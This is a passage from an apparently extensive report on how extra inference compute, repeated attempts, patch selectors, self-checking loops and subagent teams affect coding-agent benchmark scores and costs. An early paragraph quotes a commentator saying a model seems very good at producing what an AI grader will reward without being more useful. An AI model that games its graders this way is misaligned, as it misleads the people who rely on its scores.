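Data from outside OpenAI also suggest that the new models write less. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) reports results from a system where coding models compete on developers' real work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced about as much reasoning as their opponents, while both GPT-6.2 models produced unusually little. micjm suspects that OpenAI tuned the GPT-6.2 models to save money and connects this with their poor reception.

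Users' reactions to the models are a reason for caution about the benchmark gains. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the models "very token-efficient". But Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback from users, and says the model solves extremely hard problems yet often misunderstands what the user wants. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. Such a model could score higher with fewer tokens without being more useful to a programmer.

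The savings may not extend to the highest effort setting. In Willison's pelican test, GPT-6.2 Astra cost 17.70 cents at xhigh effort, one step below max, compared with 33.85 cents for GPT-6 Astra. At max, the newer model cost more, because moving up from xhigh multiplied its cost by 5 and the older model's by 1.9. Allowing for the price cut, the newer model used about 75% more tokens at max than its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Sol, whose price had not changed, cost 34% less than GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort, 25% more at xhigh and about the same at max. Each result comes from a single drawing, but the differences show why claims about token savings should specify the effort setting.

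Claude Fable 5.2 appears to depend more on high spending for its best results. It came first in Artificial Analysis's general ranking at max effort, using unusually many tokens. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. Both models have the same input and output token prices, so most of the cost difference must come from the number of tokens they use. However, OpenAI is a competitor, and the Fable result excludes nine tasks on which another model had taken over.

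Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 generates output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less per token. Neither change reduces the number of tokens a task needs. The earlier Fable 5 led on FrontierCode at medium effort, which is better evidence of an improvement that doesn't depend on maximum effort.

### Diminishing returns per token

Section by section, the curves so far have described gains for each tenfold increase in tokens. Gains for each additional token shrink much sooner. If a score follows S = a + r log₁₀ b, the return on one more token is

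dS/db = r / (b ln 10),

which halves every time the budget doubles. With r = 9, going from 1 to 10 million tokens adds 9 points for 9 million tokens. Going from 10 to 100 million adds another 9 points, but takes 90 million. Diminishing returns of this kind are compatible with steady progress for anyone willing to keep multiplying the budget. A plateau, where even a tenfold increase adds almost nothing, is a much stricter limit.

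*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published benchmark results from older and newer models at equal numbers of inference tokens. It was a fellowship project with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants international limits on training compute. The paper groups models by the half-year of their release and averages the ten best scores at each token level. In every group, the average rose with more tokens and then stopped rising. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could also use more tokens before reaching their peak.

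Most of these tests consist of questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects. Each point on the curves also averages a different group of models, so a plateau might appear because weaker models use the most tokens. A plateau therefore doesn't prove that any one model would stop improving.

The analysis found no consistent change over time in how steeply scores rise with tokens. This is compatible with the results of McFadyen and colleagues, which varied by benchmark. They found that newer models had steeper curves on Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag challenges, where a model can run programs and learn from the results, but found almost no steepening on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench. Newer models may make better use of what they learn from running programs, whereas on plain questions they mostly start from a higher score.

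Ruiloba Portilla also estimated how many inference tokens can replace a given amount of training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 1.6 million inference tokens, while those trained with around 10²⁵ needed 111,300. These token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4, which would match Ord's rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of inference is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training. The smaller difference means that inference was a slightly better substitute for training than this rule implies. More inference can replace training only until the smaller model's score plateaus.

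Two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day, after training the larger one with nine times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the larger one had less room to improve. The exact ratio is uncertain because each model was tested at only three effort settings, but the SciCode result fits the pattern on Terminal-Bench, where extra tokens in a long run helped the stronger model more.

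## Repeated attempts and self-checking with the model held fixed

A model can solve more tasks with its weights unchanged if the system around it makes several attempts and picks one, or checks a patch and repairs the faults it finds. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) raised the scores of five models by 4 to 16 percentage points this way in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*. Gains this large sometimes lift a weaker model above a stronger one of about the same age that makes a single attempt. These gains would often be larger if systems could recognize a correct patch without seeing the hidden tests, because models regularly produce a correct patch but submit a different one.

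### How coverage grows with more attempts

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives the formula used earlier:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.4 and five attempts, coverage is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

A model that scores 40% on a benchmark will not usually solve 92% of the tasks in five attempts, though, because p varies from task to task. Suppose p is 0.8 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half. The average score for a single attempt is still 40%. But five attempts solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so coverage is just under 50%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

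Real benchmarks are partly all-or-nothing in this way. When Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 sixteen times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 70.9% of attempts succeeded. If every task had that chance of success, the model would have solved nearly all of them at least once in sixteen attempts, but it solved 85.4%. It solved 209 tasks every time and 73 tasks never, so extra attempts could make a difference only on the other 218.

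*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) was an early study of repeated sampling on SWE-bench and other problems. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, whose researchers worked on it, reports that coverage often rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of samples was multiplied by a given factor. An exponentiated power law, exp(−a k⁻ᵇ) with fitted constants a and b, often described the curve well. Coverage of a whole benchmark rises more slowly than the formula for a single task suggests, because the later successes come from tasks where p is very small.

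Later work has focused more on revising the samples and choosing among them. In *CodeMonkeys* (2025), the model wrote a test script alongside each draft edit and revised both together, and the system ran this process many times for each issue. *EGSS*, by Mao, Lei and colleagues, names two obstacles to practical use: the cost of large sets of attempts and the lack of a reliable way to choose the best one.

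### Choosing which patch to submit

One way to choose between patches is to run tests. A project's existing tests show whether a patch breaks something that used to work, but they rarely cover the bug in the issue, because developers usually add those tests with the fix. The model can write its own test to reproduce the bug, but this helps only if it has interpreted the issue correctly.

Voting works well when answers are easy to compare, as in mathematics. Two correct programs rarely match line for line, so a vote on code has to compare what they do. *S* (2025) took a majority vote by running 16 programs on generated inputs, grouping them by their results, and picking one at random from the largest group. The paper's own method, which combines sampling, revision and selection by running code, beat this vote by 9.9% with one reasoning model. It beat self-debugging by 15.6%, but self-debugging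 revised a single program for only two rounds, so it used far less compute.

A vote picks the wrong answer when one mistake is more common than the correct solution. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, uses a standard formula for how much shared mistakes reduce the value of N votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two attempts. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent votes.

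The remaining option is to have a model judge the patches. The judge can be the model that wrote them, a different model, or a small network trained on attempts with known results.

Any checker makes two kinds of mistake, and accepting wrong patches usually does more damage than rejecting correct ones. If a checker accepts a share a of correct patches and a share w of wrong ones, an accepted patch is correct with probability

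pa / (pa + (1 − p)w).

Suppose 40% of a model's patches are correct (p = 0.4), and a checker accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, it accepts 36 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted patches are correct. If the checker instead accepts 50% of wrong patches, it accepts 30 wrong ones, and the share of accepted patches that are correct falls to about 55%.

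A system that keeps trying until the better checker accepts something will be right 75% of the time on such a task, whether it is allowed five attempts or five hundred. On a task with p = 0.05, it will be right only 19% of the time.

Variation between tasks further reduces the gain from checking. When p is 0.8 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, the better checker accepts a correct patch on 95% of the solvable tasks, but it also eventually accepts a wrong patch on every unsolvable one. The total score is 47%, only 7 percentage points more than a single attempt.

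### How well selectors do on real patches

Kim and colleagues had each model judge its own attempts in a tournament. The model summarized every attempt, then compared the summaries in pairs, with eight votes per pair, until one attempt was left. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the four models they analyzed picked the successful one 61% to 67% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 78% to 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Guessing would give 50%. Terminal-Bench is probably easier to judge because the output of a command often shows whether it worked, while SWE-bench requires a judge to predict how small differences in code will affect hidden test results.

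For Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing one of sixteen attempts in this way raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.4% to 73.6%. A perfect selector would have reached the coverage of 83.4%, so the tournament achieved 39% of the possible gain. On Terminal-Bench, the tournament raised the score from 40.6% to 54.6%, or 53% of the possible gain.

The method of choosing among attempts can matter more than the number of attempts. *SWE-World* (2026) compared three trained verifiers on the same patches from a 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. With eight attempts, two existing verifiers raised the score to 59.4% and 59.6%, while the paper's own verifier raised it to 68.2%. The existing verifiers output a score directly, whereas the new one first predicts a report of which tests would pass. Writing this report probably also uses more tokens.

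Some methods of choosing among a model's attempts do little better than choosing at random. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that random choice among one model's attempts scored about 59% on SWE-bench Verified. Choosing with critics from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, scored 58% to 61%, and the paper's own method scored 64% to 65%.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about selection in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. Their benchmark mixes coding with search, reasoning and tool use, and agents have to find the right tools in one large collection. Going from one attempt to four raised coverage by about half on average. When agents chose among their own attempts, their results consistently fell short of this coverage and sometimes got worse as the number of candidates grew. GPT-5 generally judged the attempts less well than the agents themselves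 did. Li and colleagues suggest that models can assess their own solutions more easily because they are more familiar.

When agents judged each attempt separately, Li and colleagues scored them only on the attempts that were correct, so an agent that accepted everything would have got a perfect score. If they scored GPT-5 the same way, it may have looked worse only because it was stricter. Their other main test, in which agents compared attempts in pairs, does not have this flaw, and results on it also fell short of coverage.

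Better selection methods might explain part of the difference between these results and the tournament's. Kim and colleagues found that models chose better when they read short summaries instead of full logs, and when they compared two candidates at a time instead of sixteen at once. More votes per pair also helped, up to about eight.

### An adversarial loop of checking and repair

A selector can't help if every patch is wrong. A self-checking loop tries to improve the patch instead, and in the adversarial version a fresh instance of the model tries to break it. For the crash in SymPy's `kernS` function, the loop might run as follows:

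1. The writer produces a patch. The scaffold passes the patch and the issue to a critic but leaves out the writer's reasoning, so that the critic does not simply follow the same argument.
2. The critic looks for an input that the patch handles wrongly. It might try nested brackets, a minus sign before a bracket, or an expression with no brackets at all, and run each one.
3. If an input fails, the critic turns it into a test. The writer decides whether the test expects the right result, then either repairs the code or rejects the test.
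4. The scaffold reruns all the tests that the writer has accepted, along with the project's own, and starts a new critic.
5. The loop ends when two critics in a row find nothing, or when the token budget runs out.

The writer and the critic have the same weights, so they are likely to misread an ambiguous issue in the same way, even if the critic starts with a fresh context that leaves out the writer's argument. One flawed SWE-bench task requires unstated warning text, which no critic could discover by testing the code. A wrong patch can also go undetected because the critic's tests are weak.

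False alarms are more dangerous, because a test that expects the wrong result can lead the writer to damage correct code. Suppose the critic finds a real fault in a share d of wrong patches, and the writer successfully repairs a share r of those. Suppose it also raises a false alarm about a share g of correct patches, and the writer breaks a share h of those. One round then changes the success rate by

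(1 − p)dr − pgh.

In an invented example, d, r and h are all 0.5 and g is 0.2. A model that is right 40% of the time gains 15 points from repairs and loses 4 to false alarms, for a net gain of 11. A model that is right 90% of the time gains 2.5 points and loses 9, for a net loss of 6.5. With this critic, the loop stops helping once the model is right more than 71% of the time. Stronger models therefore need critics that raise fewer false alarms.

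*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 initially solved 142 of 281 spreadsheet tasks, but its final answers after repeated refinement solved only 127. Separate attempts solved 154 when a perfect selector chose among them. The 154 is too optimistic because it assumes perfect selection, but the 15-task drop from refinement doesn't depend on a selector.

Many published critics are less adversarial than the loop above. *Opera* (2026) describes earlier systems that review an agent's log at intervals or write criteria for judging patches to a particular project. Opera itself uses extra compute to diagnose and correct a run in progress.

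Li and colleagues tested a loop in which GPT-5 checked the work of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those two models then revised it. The loop raised their scores, most clearly on coding, but as the runs got longer, scores still levelled off or fell, as they did without the checker. GPT-5 is also stronger than the models it checked, so some of the gain came from its weights and not only from the extra checking.

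### What happens without the checker

The fairest test of a checker would remove it and use the same number of tokens for something else, such as another attempt. Several experiments come close, but they don't keep token use equal.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed how often agents wrote their own tests on SWE-bench Verified. They asked two models that did not always write tests to do so, and told two that nearly always did to stop. These are the changes from each model's usual behavior:

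| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

The largest change was 2.6 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. Writing tests may still have some value, since the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, and both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks. The experiment also did not remove all self-checking, because the agents could still run the project's existing tests and short checks on the command line.

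The contents of the agents' test files help to explain the small effect. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four statements that print a value for every one that checks a value. Printing shows a model what the code does, but is not an attempt to break it. More than half of the checks in each model's tests required one exact result, which the model had to work out for itself, so a model that misunderstood the issue could easily write the same mistake into its test.

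Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many tokens without new tests, so two attempts at a task without them would use only slightly more tokens than one attempt with them. Chen and colleagues did not compare the results of these two approaches.

In the observational study *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) also credits harder thinking over extra tools, such as browser-based testing. An observational study is weaker evidence than an experiment that adds or removes a tool.

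*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) removed a model judge and recorded the cost. The system produces ten patches per issue. After the first attempt, about half of the attempts resume from the middle of an earlier one. To choose where to resume, the system discards attempts whose patches broke existing tests, then favors steps that the agent reached after opening an unusual set of files and steps where the agent wrote many paragraphs of reasoning. It then restores the files to their state at the chosen step and lets the agent continue in a different direction.

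On 50 tasks, Ding and Zhang compared these rules with two other ways of choosing where to resume:

| Choice of step | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | $1.53 |
| Model as judge | 54% | $3.31 |
| SWE-Replay's rules | 60% | $1.52 |

With so few tasks, the 2-point difference between the judge and random choice is a single task. The judge brought no visible benefit, but it cost $1.87 per task, more than the coding agent did.

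### Learning from earlier attempts

In their full method, Kim and colleagues used the tournament twice. A model made sixteen attempts at a task, and the tournament reduced the summaries of those attempts to four. The model then made sixteen new attempts, each starting from the original files but with the four summaries to read. A final tournament picked one patch to submit. In total, the method used 32 attempts and 216 judging votes per task.

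| Model | SWE-bench Verified: one attempt | Full method | Coverage of first 16 | Terminal-Bench 2.0: one attempt | Full method | Coverage of first 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 47.0% | 59.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.6% | 86.0% | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4% | 75.6% | 83.4% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 37.9% | 48.9% | 60.2% |
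| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 69.8% | 79.0% | 31.3% | 38.6% | 51.1% |

To find out how much the selector contributed, Kim and colleagues replaced it with a random choice on 100 SWE-bench tasks. Sonnet 4.5's single attempts averaged 69.9% in the first round. In the second round, they averaged 70.9% when each attempt read a summary of one earlier attempt, 75.1% when it read summaries of four chosen at random, and 78.1% when the tournament chose the four. Most of the gain therefore came from reading several summaries. Selection added 3 points, and 2.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It required no extra coding attempts, but it used more tokens because each selection took 96 votes.

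The second round mainly made the models more consistent. The number of SWE-bench tasks that Opus 4.5 solved in all sixteen attempts rose from 209 to 350. But the number it never solved rose from 73 to 94, which lowered coverage from 85.4% to 81.2%. On some tasks where only a few attempts had succeeded, the tournament probably passed summaries of failed attempts to the new attempts, which repeated the same mistakes.

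Entirely new solutions were rare. In the second round, Opus 4.5 solved one SWE-bench task and five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed in all sixteen earlier attempts. The method improves reliability much more than reach, to use the terms in which McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations.

The second round also took fewer steps, because the agents already had information about where to look. Opus 4.5 averaged 14 steps per SWE-bench attempt, down from 41. But a selector had less room to improve the results afterward. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared a successful and a failed SWE-bench attempt from this round, it picked the successful one only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The final tournament raised its score by 0.4 points.

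### When to start again

A system with tokens left can also continue its current session or start a new one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares these options using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means odds of 10 to 1 of winning. Suppose one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, all of the same average quality. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are 10 to 1 that the best attempt comes from the side with ten. Multiplying the number of independent attempts by ten therefore always adds 400 points.

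Across four agent systems and budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, long sessions kept improving, but after a certain point a system would gain more by starting a new session than by continuing. McFadyen and colleagues saw a similar change on coding tasks, where ten short attempts beat one long attempt only when the total budget was large. The calculation assumes that the system can tell which result is best, so restarting would help less if selection were unreliable.

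An agent can largely judge its own progress when speeding up a program, because it can time the result. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, had Kimi K2.7 optimize programs for graphics chips. Without any way to shorten its context, the agent almost always filled its context window before reaching the limit of 200 steps, and the programs ended up 1.30 times as fast on average. When the scaffold deleted old material to make room, the speedup rose to 2.23 times after 200 steps and 3.58 times after 400. An apparent limit of the model can therefore be caused by its context window filling up.

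### Null results from a mathematics competition

Nitarach gained much less from extra techniques on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with one graphics chip and a five-hour limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each problem, and a vote among them decided the answer. This solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. None of more than 20 variations in the prompts and sampling settings reliably improved on that average. A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, but only 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it.

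The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31.0 problems with eight attempts and only 26 with 32 attempts. The total time was the same, so each of the 32 attempts was shorter and less likely to succeed. Dividing a fixed budget among too many attempts can therefore reduce the number of problems solved, but this result isn't evidence that more compute is useless.

Choosing better among the attempts could still have helped. The competition's organizers found that gpt-oss-120b could solve about 45.5 problems in at least one of 20 attempts, around 6 more than it solved by voting. Nitarach did not test a verifier, so the negative result applies only to prompts and voting. It is weak evidence about coding, where a selector can run the candidate programs.

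Nitarach also reports a slightly negative correlation between the errors of different attempts, but this is not evidence that shared mistakes are not a problem. The formula behind the estimate gives −1/(N − 1) for any mixture of right and wrong answers across N attempts, such as −0.143 for eight attempts, regardless of whether the model repeats its mistakes.

### Can a weaker model catch a stronger one?

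With enough attempts and a reasonable selector, a weaker model can often close a gap of about 5 points, and sometimes 10. Doing so usually costs more than running the stronger model once, unless the scaffold also makes each attempt much cheaper. The gap between model generations can be too large to close this way.

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 with the full method beat a single attempt by Opus 4.5 on both benchmarks. But it took about 29 times as many steps on SWE-bench Verified and 19 times as many on Terminal-Bench, not counting the summaries and votes. Sonnet's tokens are cheaper than Opus's, but by a much smaller factor. GPT-5, the oldest model in the group, scored below a single attempt by Opus 4.5 even with the full method. GPT-5's coverage was higher than Opus's single-attempt score on both benchmarks, so it would have come out ahead with a perfect selector.

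Nguyen and colleagues provide the best comparison of costs. They ran the open-weight Kimi K2.6 up to three times on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and compared it with single runs of stronger models in the same scaffold. The costs are for the whole benchmark:

| Model | Attempts per task | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 59.2% | $30.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 62.9% | $44.53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 | 64.0% | $91.65 |
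| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 | 64.7% | $64.63 |
| Kimi K2.6 with compaction | 2 | 65.9% | $38.67 |
| Kimi K2.6 with compaction | 3 | 69.7% | $58.01 |

Three ordinary attempts with Kimi cost 42% more than one attempt with GPT-5.3 Codex and scored slightly lower. With compaction, Kimi scored 5 points higher than Codex and cost 10% less. Compaction keeps the context short, so the model processes less text at each step. Whenever the context reached 16,000 tokens, the scaffold deleted long tool outputs and shortened older tool calls, but kept the latest turns unchanged.

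The second comparison favors Kimi, because the stronger models ran without this form of compaction, which might have cut their costs too. The selector also had an advantage that many users would lack, because it was trained on graded attempts by another model, GLM 5.1. It was a small classifier that used features such as the number of steps and how many lines a solution shared with the other attempts.

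Kimi's three compacted attempts also matched the 69.4% that Anthropic reported for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. But they remained far behind GPT-5.5, which scored 83.1%. GPT-5.5 ran in a different scaffold, which may account for some of the difference. Even a perfect selector would have raised Kimi's score only to 74.2%. GPT-5.5 gained just 3.4 points from five attempts and a verifier, at five times the cost.

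Ten attempts with one of Google's older Gemini models solved fewer tasks than a single attempt with a newer one. Using SWE-Replay's method, Ding and Zhang got 60.2% on SWE-bench Verified from ten attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $1.32 per task. Gemini 3 Pro solved 74.2%, 14 points more, in one attempt with the same type of minimal scaffold in the baseline runs that Chen and colleagues used. Ten separate attempts with Gemini 3 Pro cost Ding and Zhang $2.88 per task, so one would cost about $0.29, less than a quarter of the cost of the ten attempts with the older model. The ten attempts with Gemini 3 Pro solved 75.4%, about one point more than the single attempt, but small differences in setup between the two studies could account for a gap that size.

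## Splitting a task among subagents

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer coding systems in which a lead agent can hand parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel. Like repeated attempts, this adds inference compute without changing the weights, but each agent does a different part of the task. In recent controlled coding tests, teams of agents often did no better than single agents and beat them by at most about 7 points, usually at two to five times the cost. Teams have done much better on work that splits into pieces a computer can check individually, such as a formal mathematical proof.

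### How a lead divides the work

Engineers call this pattern fan-out. Suppose the task is to build a web app for booking meeting rooms. A team might go about it like this:

1. The lead reads the specification and looks for parts that different agents can build separately, such as the database, the API (the code that answers requests for data) and the pages that users see.
2. It writes down how the parts must fit together. The API might have to return every booking with a field called `start_time`.
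3. The scaffold starts a subagent for each part. The subagent's context begins with the lead's instructions and perhaps the specification, but leaves out the lead's earlier work.
4. Each subagent runs its own loop of tool calls, often on its own copy of the code, and sends back a short report. Its failed commands and long test logs stay in its own context.
5. The lead merges the code, runs the complete app, and either repairs the faults or hands them back to a subagent.

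*The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) describes setups that range in size from a first subagent to parallel teams whose work has to pass quality checks.

A model may also not use subagents when it can. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes questions about large codebases, which suit delegation because an agent has to explore many modules. Claude Opus 4.6 started at least one subagent in 96.5% of its trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%, although both had a tool for starting them. So even if a leaderboard names a scaffold that supports subagents, readers can't tell whether the model used any.

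### Where a gain could come from

The simplest explanation for a team of agents doing better than a single agent is that the team uses more tokens. Five agents that each work as long as the single agent use five times the inference compute, and the single agent might have gained just as much by working longer.

Separate contexts can help even when total compute stays the same. Models tend to use their context less well as it fills with old logs and abandoned ideas. A subagent working on the database reads mostly what concerns the database, and the lead agent reads its report instead of all the files behind it. But a single agent can also get this benefit if the scaffold cleans up its context, as the experiments with compaction showed.

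Teams can also give their members different roles, such as programmer and tester. If all the agents have the same weights, a role consists only of instructions and tools. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of agents that built a computer game. It made little difference whether a swarm was told to form a particular type of team, had a chief executive who assigned the work, or organized itself.

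Assigning roles has a clearer benefit when the helper is a cheaper model. In *Delegent* (2026), a strong model makes the code changes and delegates investigation and testing to a small, fast model. This is meant to cut the cost without lowering the score, but the score then depends on both models.

The last possible benefit is a shorter wait. If a share f of a job has to happen in sequence and k subagents divide the rest equally, the job takes

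f + (1 − f)/k

of the original time. With f = 0.2 and five subagents, that is 36%. A faster finish does not raise a benchmark score unless the benchmark has a time limit, but it matters to a programmer who is waiting for the result.

### What the division costs

Because an agent rereads its whole context at every step, one that starts with s tokens and adds t more at each of n steps reads about

ns + tn²/2

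tokens in total. Take an invented job with s = 30,000, t = 1,000 and n = 200. A single agent reads about 26 million tokens. If four subagents split the job perfectly and take 50 steps each, they read only 11 million between them, because no context grows as long.

A team should therefore be cheaper to run if it does no extra work. But subagents explore the same files, write their own tests, and sometimes redo work that the lead rejects. In this example, the team loses its advantage once each subagent takes about 88 steps instead of 50, even before counting what the lead reads.

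Much of the extra work can go into review. *Tokenomics* (Shihab, 2026) analyzed 30 projects by ChatDev, a multi-agent framework that takes software through stages such as design, coding and testing. Code review used 59.4% of the tokens on average, and input made up 53.9% of all tokens. The study didn't include a single agent for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this token use came from dividing the work among agents.

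Parts built separately may also fail to work together. If one subagent's code returns `start_time` and another's looks for `startTime`, both can pass their own tests while the finished page shows no bookings. The lead finds the fault only when it runs the whole app.

Agents in large teams also lose track of what the others are doing. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours in a shared code repository. As the swarms grew, a smaller share of their pull requests ended up in the game. The 80-agent swarms running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Identical models tend to make the same choices at the same time. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch with the same name.

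Newer models coordinated better. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, though mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and merged most of their work. The ability to coordinate therefore comes partly from the model itself. Every swarm still produced a bad game.

### Fifty web apps, with and without a team

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested agent teams and higher reasoning effort, separately and together. In October 2026, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 complete web apps from written specifications. Each model worked both alone and as the lead of a team, at medium and at max effort. A lead could run up to five subagents at once. It had instructions to divide the app into independent parts, give every part to a subagent, and then combine and check the results. Browser agents clicked through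 every finished app, and the score is the average share of an app's tests that passed. Each of the eight setups ran once.

| Model | Effort | Setup | Score | Mean cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | Single agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| GPT-6 Sol | Max | Single agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
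| GPT-6 Sol | Max | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | Single agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | Single agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only Sol's team at medium effort scored significantly higher than the single agent, by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 12.4, p = 0.005), and this difference remains significant after correction for testing four pairs. The other three differences ranged from −0.3 to 3.4 points and could easily be due to chance.

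For Sol, raising the effort to max added 11.4 points without a team, and adding a team on top of that brought only another 1.4. The interaction between effort and teams is

90.4 − 84.9 − 89.0 + 77.6 = −5.9 points.

It is negative because using a team and raising effort partly substitute for each other. A single agent at max effort may find many of the faults that a team at medium effort would have found. Sol's scores were also getting close to 100%, which left less to gain, but that does not explain the whole effect, because the team's proportional reduction in failed tests shrank too. The team cut the share of failed tests by a third at medium effort, from 22.4% to 15.1%, but by only an eighth at max effort, from 11.0% to 9.6%.

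The size of the interaction is uncertain. If the team's gains at the two effort levels vary independently, Vals AI's confidence intervals imply a range of roughly −12 to 0 points. For Opus, the same calculation gives +3.7 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points. Opus already scored 91.5% alone at medium effort, so neither a team nor more effort could raise its score much.

Sol's team at medium effort cost $3.07 per app, between the costs of its single agent at medium and max effort. Interpolating between those two single-agent results gives an estimated score for one agent at $3.07 of 83.5% if scores rise linearly with dollars, or 85.3% if they rise linearly with the logarithm of dollars. The team scored 84.9%, so spending the same money on more reasoning by a single agent would probably have produced about the same gain. The team was faster, however, taking no longer than the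 medium-effort agent, while the max-effort agent took three times as long.

Opus's teams were slower than its single agents because the lead usually worked in stages. It wrote a shared specification for how the parts would fit together, then sent out successive groups of builders or testers. Sol's lead split up the app within minutes and tested the result itself. At max effort, Opus's single agent read a median of 55 million cached tokens per app. In its max-effort teams, the medians were 17 million for the lead and 224 million for the subagents. This extra reading accounts for most of the teams' extra cost. One of these teams ran out of time while checking its work, and Vals AI estimated its cost at $189.

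Choosing Opus was a better use of money than any of these teams. Opus alone at medium effort scored about a point higher than Sol's max-effort team and cost less than half as much.

These results cover one kind of software, and the instructions required the leads to delegate every part. A lead that was free to delegate only when it expected a benefit might have spent less.

### One agent and a team on the same budget

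The closest study of coding at matched budgets is *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), which compares a single agent with a main agent and its subagents at equal time and at equal cost. The agents had to build whole programs from a specification, and on some tasks they also had a working copy of the program to imitate. On randomly drawn tasks, teams with parallel subagents passed only about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than a single agent did, and they cost up to 3.8 times as much. They also produced more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, closer in structure to the original human developers' code, but the hidden tests don't measure this.

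The gain from subagents shrank between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol because a single agent running the newer model did more of the checking that once took a team. This is another negative interaction, between newer weights and extra agents. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore overstate how much today's models gain from subagents.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested up to nine models on six benchmarks, with the same tools and prompts for single agents and for four types of team. They matched the maximum total number of iterations, so each member of a team got fewer. In the design closest to fan-out, a lead assigns work to subagents that don't talk to each other. These are its average scores:

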